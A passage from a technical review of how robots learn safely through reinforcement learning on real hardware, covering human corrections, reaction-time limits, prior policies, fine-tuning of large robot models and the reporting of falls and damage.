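| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flipping in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 tests of every task, and on most tasks imitation learning succeeded much less often. The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took six hours.

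The gain in speed comes from the discount factor. Suppose the arm acts ten times a second and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 2%. At the start of the attempt, success is then worth 0.36 if it comes after five seconds and 0.13 if it comes after ten. Reinforcement learning therefore favors a policy that is faster than the operator, whereas training a network to copy the operator does not.

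Luo and colleagues tested how much the corrections mattered on three tasks. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of tests with the memory card, 0% with the dashboard and 100% with the pan. It therefore needed corrections to learn the careful two-armed dashboard assembly, but not the fast pan flip.

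At the start of training, the operator intervenes often and for long stretches. Later, short corrections are enough, and by the end of the runs that the team plotted, the share of steps under human control had fallen to zero. With HG-DAgger, that share didn't fall consistently. The share also depends on the operator's own choices, because operators are supposed to intervene less as the policy improves, so the tests without an operator are better evidence that the policy works. The team also warns against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task for the robot, which makes the critic overestimate how well the robot will do and makes training unstable.

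The evidence about damage is weaker. The computer started up after the policies had assembled the motherboard, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that training hadn't harmed the delicate parts. But for tasks with contact, the arm also ran the force-limiting controller from SERL, an earlier system that used demonstrations without corrections. The experiments don't separate the operator's role in protecting the pins from the controller's.

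### The takeover as a penalty

HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does after taking over, whereas *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from the decision to take over. RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when an intervention begins and needs no other description of the task.

The critic becomes much like a safety critic, except that a failure is whatever makes the operator step in. The operator has to recognise trouble but needn't be good at fixing it, so the policy can become better at the task than the operator.

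Penalizing a policy for interventions teaches it to avoid interventions, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. The policy receives no penalty for damage the operator overlooks, and if the operator stops paying attention, a harmful policy scores as well as a safe one.

A penalty at the moment of takeover also comes after the action that caused it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty over the steps before:

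$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda \rho^i, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, I-1.$$

Here $t$ is the policy's last step before the takeover, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $\rho$, a number below 1, shrinks the penalty for earlier steps because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. But if the operator needs 0.3 seconds to react and the arm takes ten steps a second, the last three steps happened while the operator was reacting. With $\rho = 0.5$, the step that alarmed them gets an eighth of the full penalty. The critic partly makes up for this by passing later penalties back to earlier actions.

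The Res-HIL operators also followed a written rule: take over when the robot's motion was likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot couldn't undo, and return control once it could recover. This rule makes interventions comparable between runs, although the count still doesn't separate dangerous motions from those that only waste time. Starting from a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, Res-HIL outperformed HIL-SERL on all five tasks after ten minutes of training.

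### When the correction misleads the learner

When an operator rescues a failing attempt, training can reward the mistake that came before the rescue. Suppose the arm drifts off course, the operator steers it back and the attempt succeeds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that the reward for success then spreads back to the drifting, and the policy learns to drift.

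An exact critic wouldn't have this problem, because its training target is based on the action the policy would take next, not the one the operator took. But the operator overrode the policy's action, so its outcome is unknown. The critic has to estimate the action's value, and the closest example in its data is a successful rescue.

Their method, PACT, looks for the stretch before each takeover where progress went backwards, using a network that learned from demonstrations how far along a task is. It then compares the critic's ratings of two actions at the moment of takeover:

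$$A = \max\big(0,\; Q(s, a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}})\big).$$

If the critic scores the policy's action at 0.6 and the operator's at 0.5, the program lowers the critic's targets for the bad stretch by up to 0.1, with the largest reductions at the end of the stretch. Across five tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

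PACT assumes that the operator's action was the better one, which is reasonable for an arm with a simple gripper but much less so for a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026) describes how a person takes over a humanoid with jointed hands. A supervisor sees trouble coming and pauses the policy. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset, copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before the supervisor switches control. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first, or pull the hand back, while they adjust to the robot's position.

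HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's corrections, produced a hesitant policy that did worse than the one it started from on both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. *ROVE* separates the operator's adjustment period from the useful recovery that follows and places a penalty at the boundary between them. Its critic also gives more weight to the best outcomes in the data than to the average ones. Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% with the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster.

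*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the exact correction and treats a takeover as a sign that the operator preferred one action to another. Training pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, and the pull weakens as the critic's rating of the policy's own action catches up with its rating of the operator's. In one task, the arm had to press a bell from above. When trained without the preferences, it tended to rush in and slide sideways near the button, which risked tipping the bell over.

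### Reducing the operator's work

Operators may control the robot for a third to a half of the training time, and several projects from 2026 try to hand this work to a program. UniIntervene, by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, steps in when the robot stops making progress. It estimates progress $V$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds up recent shortfalls:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\big],$$

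where $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step and $\gamma_r$ makes older steps count for less. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the robot has been stuck for five steps. Ignoring $\gamma_r$, the score is 0.07 if the robot is 30% of the way through the task and 0.01 if it is 90% through, where a pause is more likely to be careful alignment. When the score is high enough, the program searches its records for a similar failure, finds a good state that the robot reached afterwards and steers towards one like it.

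On five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a reduction of 57%. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues describe this rise of 7 percentage points as an 8.6% improvement, which is relative to the starting rate. With 20 tests per task, a gap of this size could be due to chance, and the two methods tied at 83.7% in a later comparison by some of the same researchers. Human control still fell in that comparison, from 54.0% to 18.8%.

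*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns during training when to help the policy. It can leave the policy in control, steer the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program written for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. Each use of these two kinds of help slightly reduces the reward, and the policy periodically has to work alone to test whether it still needs help. On average across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps. In the longest run, which involved moving a ring and lasted more than two hours, they controlled it for 0.30% of steps, or about 24 seconds. The average success rate was 89.7%.

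On average, the automatic helpers and the operator together controlled the robot for 56% of the steps. In the two tasks where the team tried training without the task program, the policy learned nothing. Much of the operator's work had therefore moved to whoever wrote that program.

Someone also had to stay at the controls. Lin and colleagues report that people stepped in mainly in the early stages, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Deng and colleagues say their system still needs a person for rare or unsafe failures, but conclude that the main problem with this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. That is probably true of a force-limited arm at a table. These methods mostly relieve the operator of teaching. The operator must still watch for danger, and may find it hard to stay alert with only 24 seconds of work in two hours.

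HIL-SERL scored lower when other laboratories used it as a baseline in these comparisons than in its original tests, where it had perfect scores. Its average success rate ranged from 58% to 84%, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with a memory card. The arms, tasks, training times and operators all differed, so these results don't contradict the original ones, but a new team shouldn't expect 100%.

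WHIRL, built for a robot hand with 16 joints, comes closest to using interventions as safety information (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*). The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then moves the arm with a SpaceMouse and the fingers with a sensor glove. The robot's fingers are rarely in the same position as the operator's at that moment, so the program applies only the glove's movements since the takeover. Otherwise, the hand would snap to the operator's pose and might crush or drop what it was holding.

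A small world model learns to predict, among other things, the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will take over at the next step. The policy then gets an extra push towards actions with a high value of

$$\hat r - \alpha_d\, \hat d - \alpha_i\, \hat p - \alpha_u\, u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the probability that the attempt ends, $u$ the disagreement among several copies of the model, and the $\alpha$s are weights. An operator usually steps in before the object falls, so $\hat p$ gives an earlier warning than the failure itself. Yin and colleagues keep this term out of the critic, because it measures one person's habits and not the true cost of a state.

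The operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace, was losing the object, or had dropped it. WHIRL succeeded in 27 of 30 tests at picking up and placing an object, compared with 18 for a similar method without the world model. On the drawer task, it cut the share of steps under human control at the end of training from 11.3% to 1.8%, an 84% reduction and the largest of the five tasks. Each method had only one run per task, and the same operator supervised every run, knowing which method was in use.

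### What a person is too slow to prevent

A person can prevent an accident only if

$$t_{\text{warning}} > t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{stop}},$$

where $t_{\text{warning}}$ is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm, and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the robot needs to stop or change course. Suppose the reaction takes 0.3 seconds. A robot that acts 20 times a second has carried out six more actions by then. An object falling from a height $h$ of 0.3 metres lands after

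$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3}{9.8}} \approx 0.25 \text{ seconds},$$

so it is on the floor before the operator has moved.

Falls are nearly as fast. A rough model of a small four-legged robot is a pole with its weight 25 centimetres above the ground. If the pole starts from rest at a tilt of $\theta_0$, its tilt after $t$ seconds is about $\theta_0 \cosh(t\sqrt{g/h})$, where $h$ is now the height of the weight. It tips from 10 degrees to 30, the tilt at which the A1's episodes ended, in 0.28 seconds. A humanoid with its weight at 90 centimetres takes about half a second, but it hits the ground much harder.

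| What goes wrong | Time to harm | Can a person prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hand drops an object from 0.3 m | 0.25 s | No |
| A small four-legged robot tips from 10 to 30 degrees | 0.28 s | No |
| A car at 3 m/s is 1 m from a tyre | 0.33 s | No, because it also has to brake |
| An arm at 0.05 m/s is 0.1 m from a fragile part | 2 s | Yes |
| A robot walking at 0.3 m/s is 1 m from the edge of its mat | 3.3 s | Yes |
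| A stalled knee motor overheats | About half an hour | Yes, if someone can see its temperature |

A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic when the operator has to judge whether anything is wrong. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues took 0.8 seconds on average to judge a frame, and they ruled out human oversight for inherently fast real-world tasks. HIL-SERL had the same limitation in its Jenga task, where Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical and used recorded demonstrations instead.

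An operator can gain time by stepping in as soon as the arm appears to be heading the wrong way. This works for slow movements, but it also stops some attempts that would have succeeded, and the training data doesn't show which ones they were.

A person can react in time to protect a slow arm or a slow wheeled robot, and can deal with gradual problems such as a tangled cable on almost any machine. Balance, fast driving, a slipping grasp and hard contact need automatic protection. Walking robots are also too complex to rescue manually, since nobody can steer twelve joints through a stumble with a hand controller. The robot in *ROVE* can pause before each takeover because it can safely hold still at a whiteboard, which it could not do in mid-stride.

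An operator also cannot reliably protect other people in the room, because a fast-moving hand can travel 60 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A shield is far better suited to protecting them.

A network trained to imitate the operator's judgement, like the Blocker, can react within one control step. A person can label its training examples from a recording, as slowly as they like, instead of making decisions live. But the recording has to contain dangerous moments, which is also a problem when training a safety critic.

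## Starting from a policy that already works

When a robot learns to walk from random weights, most of its falls happen before it can walk. It can skip much of this stage by starting from a *prior policy*, which already works to some degree before training on hardware begins. A prior policy can come from human demonstrations, a large model trained on many robots, or a simulator.

Starting from a working policy makes exploration safer, partly because the robot succeeds sooner. If a robot is rewarded only for finishing a task, and random movement finishes it once in a thousand attempts, the robot will fail about a thousand times before it has a success to learn from. With a policy that already succeeds 40% of the time, it needs two or three attempts. A working policy also keeps the robot in familiar situations. Small changes to a working grasp mostly produce slightly different grasps, while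 random commands can send an arm anywhere it can reach.

But a prior policy that succeeds 40% of the time gives no protection from its failures the other 60% of the time, and training can make that policy worse. In SOOPER, the cautious fallback stayed fixed while a second policy learned. Most of the projects below instead change the prior itself or override its actions.

### How a robot unlearns a good policy

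*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 100 training runs on physical robots to study how to improve policies first trained in a simulator. A Franka Panda arm had to find a cube with a camera and lift it, a Unitree Go1 had to walk at commanded speeds, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a chosen spot. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the real robots. The arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its spot.

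When the same training continued on the real robots with common settings for soft actor-critic, it was unstable, and none of the three robots improved. This happened because the critic's value estimates were still based on the simulator's physics.

Suppose the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones. In simulation, the critic learned that braking late earns a high reward. On the real floor, the car slides past its spot, so that estimate is too high. The next update uses the estimate anyway and shifts the policy towards the actions the critic overrates most, perhaps braking even later. The car then slides into positions it rarely reached in simulation, where the critic had few examples and makes larger errors. Those errors distort later updates, and after several rounds the policy can be worse than the one the robot started with.

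Real experience does correct the critic, but the policy may change too much before the correction arrives. An approximate formula from the study describes this race:

$$\text{error in one policy update} \;\le\; \beta_\pi\, C\, q^{M}\, e.$$

Here $e$ is how far the critic is from fitting the current data, $q$ is the fraction of that error left after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before each policy update. $\beta_\pi$ is the size of the policy's steps, and $C$ measures how strongly the critic's errors affect them. If each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining error, 90% is left after one update but only 12% after 20. The formula assumes that the critic is already close to the right answer, which may not be true after a large change in physics, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

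Keeping old data slows the spiral by steadying the critic while it adapts. At first, half of the training examples come from the old store and half from the real robot. The share of new data then rises to 100%, because simulated examples don't match the real robot's physics and training has to phase them out. Learning also improved on all three robots as the team added data from earlier hardware runs.

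If the old data isn't available, for example because another laboratory shared only the policy, the team can run the policy unchanged and train on the resulting data. The arm and the Go1 each collected 5,000 steps this way, and the car collected 1,250, about 21 seconds of driving. Without this warm start, the Go1 and the car got noticeably worse during training, while the arm still learned well.

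The third remedy is to update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. On all three robots, training worked with this change but failed, even after a warm start, when the policy and critic updated together with equal step sizes. The hardware comparison changed both the update frequency and the step size, so it doesn't show which matters more.

With these remedies, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including time for resets and sending data over the internet. After 20 attempts, or about 83 seconds of driving, the car parked faster and more accurately.

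The study repeated each experiment three times. A policy that doesn't collapse probably crashes less often, but the study measured reward, not collisions or falls. People still reset the robots and kept them safe.

In the Go1 experiment, As and colleagues deliberately weakened the prior by training it on a narrow range of speeds. A policy trained on the full range walked well on the real robot without further training. That policy had trained on 8,192 simulated robots under varied conditions. A policy trained on only 128 scored about as well in simulation but was less stable on hardware, so a good score in simulation didn't show that the prior was safe to start from.

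Unlearning may also explain why the humanoid's performance in Robot Trains Robot collapsed when the team adjusted its whole policy, although the team didn't investigate whether the critic caused the collapse.

### Learning safer movements in a rough simulator

A simulator good enough to teach a whole task can take months to tune, and some things, such as a sponge wiping ink off a board, are very hard to simulate. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) used a simulator only to teach a robot a set of reasonably safe movements. The robot, a Tiago with wheels and two arms, then learned on hardware to wipe a whiteboard and clear rubbish from a table. Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build, and the simulated whiteboard had no marks on it.

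In the simulator, the robot learns to carry out movements that it selects with a short code. Each part of the code should control one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. The reward for part $i$ is

$$\log q(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q(z^i \mid s^{\neg i}),$$

where $z^i$ is that part of the code, $s^i$ is the thing it should control, $s^{\neg i}$ is everything else, and $q$ is the probability that a network assigns to the correct code after seeing only those things. If the movement of the base makes the base code easy to guess, the robot earns reward. If the camera's direction gives it away too, the robot loses a little, because $\lambda$ is small (the recommended value is 0.1). This teaches the robot to move its base without also swinging its camera around.

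A second reward encourages caution by penalising large commands, sudden changes of command, collisions and excessive force. It has the same form in every scene.

On the real robot, the network that produces the movements stays fixed. A new policy, trained from scratch, chooses one of 1,024 codes every five seconds based on the camera image. Fifty minutes of training therefore involves 30,000 motor commands but only 600 decisions, which leaves much less to explore.

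The table compares SLAC with SERL, which trained from scratch on the robot's ordinary commands, and with RLPD, which combined real practice with simulated experience of the same task. Each cell lists successes in ten tests after training, then safety violations during training.

| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 9 / 1 | 0 / 8 | 4 / 34 |
| Wiping with an obstacle in the way | 8 / 4 | 0 / 22 | 2 / 37 |
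| Pushing rubbish onto a tray | 9 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 3 / 26 |
| Sweeping rubbish into a bag | 7 / 0 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 33 |

Most surprisingly, the last column shows that experience from a simulator doesn't necessarily make exploration safer. RLPD had simulated experience of exactly the right task, and the task reward penalised collisions, yet it caused almost three times as many violations as starting from nothing. Hu and colleagues don't explain why. A robot that has learned to head for the whiteboard may hit it more often than one that moves at random and rarely gets there.

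Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle, which was missing from the simulated scene, so the robot's movements had never been shaped to avoid it. The penalties also only discourage collisions and don't block dangerous commands as a safety filter would.

### One demonstration and a few geometric rules

A demonstration takes much less work to produce than a simulator. HIL-SERL starts with 20 or 30 demonstrations and then needs an operator to correct the robot. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration and replaces the operator with geometric rules.

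The demonstration gives a path for the gripper, recorded at a safe distance from obstacles. During training, the program tracks a short stretch of this path, which slides forward by one point at each time step. It finds the point in the stretch closest to the gripper. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from that point, the program may take over and steer it to within 5 millimetres. To avoid dragging the arm backwards, it first checks that

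$$v_{\text{path}} \cdot v_{\text{back}} \ge 0,$$

where $v_{\text{path}}$ is the direction of the path and $v_{\text{back}}$ points from the gripper to the chosen point. The condition fails if returning to the path would mean moving against its direction.

A second rule deals with getting stuck, for example when a plug catches on the edge of its socket. Before training, the team marks two points on the path, one where the arm is safely clear of the socket and one where the plug is in stable contact with it. If the gripper is between these points and advances less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps, the program moves it back to the first point and replays the demonstration up to the second.

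Under the third rule, the program stops intervening for the rest of the training once the robot finishes an attempt successfully with fewer than ten interventions. On a drawer-opening task, continuing to intervene made the policy worse after about 19,500 steps, apparently because it had come to depend on the corrections.

The team tested six tasks: inserting a plug and a USB connector, hanging three objects on hooks, and pulling open a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests of each task. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, succeeded in at most 20 of 50. HIL-SERL also succeeded in every test. Its training took 2 minutes less than AutoSERL's for the USB connector, the same time for the plug and the drawer, and longer for the hanging tasks, at 48 to 70 minutes compared with 25 to 35.

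The two kinds of help depend on each other. When the team removed the recovery rule but kept the steering, the robot did worse than it did with SERL alone, because the steering sometimes brought the plug to the point of jamming and left it there.

The rules cover only a small range of dangers. In the insertion tasks, the gripper could move just 3 centimetres to either side and rotate by about half a degree. These limits had already removed most of the ways it could cause harm. The program tracks the gripper's position but can't detect whether it has dropped the plug or whether someone's hand is in the way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration can't teach recovery from very varied failures. A person still judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

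Turning off the help removes the protection from obstacles while the policy is still changing. The Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues suggest this is risky. A more cautious version would end the steering, because steering slows learning, but keep a separate check for collisions.

### Large pretrained models that practise on real robots

Vision-language-action models, such as the one FIND's robot arm started with, are the most expensive priors to build, since pretraining can take tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Most teams therefore adapt a model that someone else trained. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence, which develops these models, launched a beta service that lets customers fine-tune its latest ones for their own robots.

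In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers improved such a model through practice, training two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. In each round of their method, Recap, the robots attempt the task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes corrects the robot. A second network learns to predict how many more steps each attempt needs. The program then marks an action as positive if the attempt went sufficiently better than predicted, and as negative otherwise. The model trains on all the actions and their marks, and during use the team asks it for positive actions.

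This removes the most dangerous step in the unlearning spiral. The model learns from actions that a robot or person carried out, and training never pushes it towards untried actions that a critic rates highly. Each round also starts from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, which the team found helps prevent drift.

Recap needs a lot of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. For boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. If every box attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, each round would take 160 hours of robot time.

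On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Progress was uneven on box assembly, where the robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round and about twice as many after the second. The team also used practice to remove one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

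At a 90% success rate, one attempt in ten still fails, and a failed espresso can mean a dropped metal filter holder or spilled coffee. Amin and colleagues don't report what the failures damaged during training. The robots still needed people to label attempts, make corrections and reset the scene.

Newer systems need much less practice, partly because they train small networks alongside the large one. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the large model and compress its internal signals into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small policy receives this list along with the movement that the large model proposes, and learns to adjust the proposal. It maximises

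$$Q(s,a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde a$ is the proposed movement and $\beta$ sets the cost of departing from it. Each decision covers ten time steps for 14 motor commands, or 140 numbers in all, which is far too many to search at random on hardware. *RL-100* and SERL can also learn within hours, but Xu and colleagues note that such systems typically train small policies without the knowledge in a large model.

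The small policy practises only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task, and the large model handles the rest. This reduces the amount of practice and the range of situations in which an experimental policy controls the robot. An operator decides when to hand over control and can step in.

The four tasks were driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, followed by 400 to 1,000 practice attempts that produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. In one test, the screw task's success rate rose from 20% to 65%. On the charger and Ethernet tasks, which the large model already did fairly reliably, the main gain was speed, with the critical part taking about a third as long.

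*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports better success rates on a different set of tasks, including routing a string of lights, flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball. If the pretrained model can't yet do a task reasonably well, the team first trains it on demonstrations until it succeeds at least about 40% of the time. A small network then produces a limited change to each movement, and the robot carries out whichever version, changed or unchanged, the critic rates highest. Unlike Xu and colleagues' system, EXPO-FT also keeps training the large pretrained model.

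Before practice, the robot succeeded in 14 to 23 of 30 tests, depending on the task. After an average of 19 minutes of practice data, it succeeded in all 30 on each of the eight tasks. Even a policy that fails one attempt in ten, however, would pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time. People also often corrected the robot early in practice, and they had to reset the scene for some tasks. On the four tasks where the team compared the two methods using the standard training budget, HIL-SERL, which had no pretrained model, averaged 5.5 successes in 30. Dong and colleagues attribute much of this gap to starting positions that varied more than in HIL-SERL's original tests.

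Large models also take longer to update than a robot takes to act, and the camera recordings they learn from can fill a computer's memory. *RLinf-USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets robots keep working while separate computers train the model and periodically send back new weights, though the robots may be running a slightly outdated policy between updates. The software stores all experience on disk, so a crash or network failure doesn't erase it, and the team says experiments can run for days or weeks. Disk storage also makes it easier to keep old data, which helped prevent unlearning. Dong and colleagues note that updating after each attempt or batch of attempts can suit a deployment's safety requirements better than updating at every step.

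### Whether staying close to the prior limits learning

Most of these methods keep the robot's behaviour close to the prior, which raises the question of whether it can learn anything really new. In theory, the limit can be strict. Recap's improved policy is based on the rule

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s)\; p(\text{better} \mid s, a)^{\beta},$$

where $p(\text{better} \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action improves on the prior, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Suppose the prior grasps a cup by its rim 90% of the time and by its handle 10% of the time, and these grasps have a 20% and an 80% chance of being an improvement. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy uses the handle 31% of the time. If the prior never used the handle, its probability would stay at zero however good that grasp was. A real network can produce actions somewhat different from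 its examples, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots find new solutions mainly through the randomness already in the policy and through human corrections.

DSRL chooses only among movements the pretrained model can already generate, and experiments suggest that this limit matters. On the Ethernet task, DSRL succeeded about as often as the method of Xu and colleagues but was much slower. On four of the EXPO-FT tasks, it averaged 19 successes in 30, barely more than the 18.8 of the model it started from. Part of the gap between DSRL and EXPO-FT on those tasks may come from human corrections, which EXPO-FT used and DSRL can't use.

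Removing the limit altogether hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Xu and colleagues did this by setting $\beta$ to zero, which left the policy no reason to stay near the large model's proposals. In another test, they kept the penalty but did not show the small policy the large model's proposals. The robot eventually did just as well on the Ethernet task but failed significantly more often during training. Measuring only the final success rate can therefore miss much of what a prior contributes to safety during training.

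A policy tied loosely to the prior can still improve on it, as two robots did by finding faster ways to carry out the same basic plan. On the Ethernet task, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned, without being shown, to press and wiggle the plug when it caught. AutoSERL's plug-insertion policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in its only demonstration.

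SLAC's policy can combine the movements from the simulator in new ways but can't change them. Hu and colleagues suggest that more delicate tasks may require training the movements further on hardware. That training could also undo the caution built into the movements, so the penalties for collisions and force would have to continue on the real robot.

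## What the safety record shows, and what simulators contributed

Papers about training on hardware carefully report the robot's speed or success rate, but they report harm much less consistently. To judge a claim that training was safe, a reader needs to know what went wrong, how much training the record covers, and how many failures happened earlier, during development or in a simulator.

### What to count

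A full safety record would include hours of practice, falls or collisions, damage, manual resets, takeovers and near misses. None of the best-known papers on robots learning to walk reports all of these.

The papers all give the training time, but they measure it differently. Smith and colleagues' step count excludes time someone spent holding the A1 in the air. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, the training times include battery changes and unspecified malfunctions, while Yang and colleagues' 45-minute session excludes battery changes and automatic repositioning. Their abstract also gives 115 minutes of hardware time, although the three sessions add up to 102. What counts as training time can change a fall rate a lot. One of the HoneyBadger runs had 15 falls, which is almost two a minute over eight minutes of practice but 0.6 a minute over the whole 25-minute session.

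The HoneyBadger team and Yang and colleagues counted falls on the physical robot, while Ha and colleagues counted them only in simulation. Wu and colleagues marked on their training curve each time the A1 fell on its back but gave no total, and Smith and colleagues gave no count. The definition of a fall also varies. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues counted a failure when the body dropped below 10 centimetres. Smith and colleagues ended an episode when the body tilted by more than 30 degrees, so a robot that tipped to 35 degrees and caught itself would fail only under their rule.

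Lupu and colleagues documented damage in the most detail, photographing the Open Ant's broken parts and suggesting likely causes. Their record is inconsistent about one broken leg, which one caption places in a trial of the simpler algorithm, SARSA(λ), and another places in a Soft Actor-Critic trial. The other walking papers don't list repairs or replaced parts, so readers can't tell whether those robots finished training in their original condition.

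Ha and colleagues counted manual resets, and Lupu and colleagues marked each interruption on their learning curves. Smith and colleagues say the number of times someone redirected the robot may have contributed to differences between runs, but they don't report it. Wu and colleagues describe their A1 as learning without resets, but it wasn't practising unattended. A person moved it whenever it reached the end of its space, without changing its pose, so it still had to get up by itself. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* reports a 100% success rate for its reset policy but doesn't give the number of attempts.

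A count of how often a recovery controller took over means little without the share of recoveries that failed. In simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, 8.7% of recoveries on the Ant robot ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, so the same number of takeovers would mean far more falls on the Ant. Yang and colleagues report how often their recovery controller was active, which at least shows whether the learning policy was becoming safer.

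None of these papers counts near misses, such as a robot that tilts to 28 degrees and then recovers. A team could count them without any new equipment, because the A1's program already reads the body's tilt 20 times a second. Near misses are probably more common than falls, so a team that counted them would notice a dangerous change in behaviour sooner.

Falls before the reported experiments are also easy to miss. A session without a fall may depend on lessons from earlier failures that nobody counted, such as those that led Smith and colleagues to choose a deeper crouch.

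### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that each training run has the same probability $p$ of a serious failure, and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The exact formula is better for small numbers of runs. After three clean runs, a common number of repetitions in hardware studies, it gives an upper limit of 63%.

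The same reasoning applies to time. If failures occur at a steady rate, $T$ minutes without one is compatible with a rate of up to $3/T$ failures a minute. Yang and colleagues had two sessions without a fall, totaling 74 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as one fall every 25 minutes. They report fewer than five falls in the 28-minute balancing session. If there were four, the upper bound is about nine falls in 28 minutes, or one every three minutes.

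A robot that is still learning is unlikely to fall at a steady rate. Most falls come before it can walk, so an hour of later walking without falls is almost no evidence about the first ten minutes of the next training run. To learn about those minutes, a team has to restart training from an untrained policy many times.

The runs usually aren't independent either. The same people train the same robot on the same floor, often within a few days. Ten clean runs on foam don't show what will happen on tiles, and a gear that wears a little in each run may survive the first ten and break in the eleventh. A team may also keep changing the set-up until a run goes well and then report that run. In all these cases, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

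Showing that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs without a failure. If each run lasts 20 minutes, that is 100 hours of training, which is possible for a small robot. Showing that fewer than 0.1% fail takes 1,000 hours. A bound of a few per cent may be good enough if a failure only scrapes the robot's shell, but not if it could injure someone. Establishing a much lower bound by repeating the experiment would take too long, so the evidence has to come from the design, for example from a motor too weak to hurt anyone or a fence that keeps people away.

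### What a fall costs

The number of falls matters less if each one does little damage. In *Berkeley Humanoid*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded 38 outdoor falls of an armless humanoid that weighed 16 kilograms and stood 85 centimetres tall. It fell 15 times on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, six on stone brick and three on a running track. The team reported only two hardware failures, caused by loose screws and glue, and could usually restart the robot within 3 to 5 seconds.

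This is good evidence that a small humanoid can survive ordinary falls. But the falls happened while the team was testing and debugging a robot whose walking policies came from a simulator. A robot running an untrained policy might thrash its legs on the way down, and it would fall far more often. The simulated Booster T1 fell 437 times before it learned to walk. At two hardware failures per 38 falls, one such training run would cause about 23 failures.

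Larger robots also hit the ground with more energy. A rough upper estimate is
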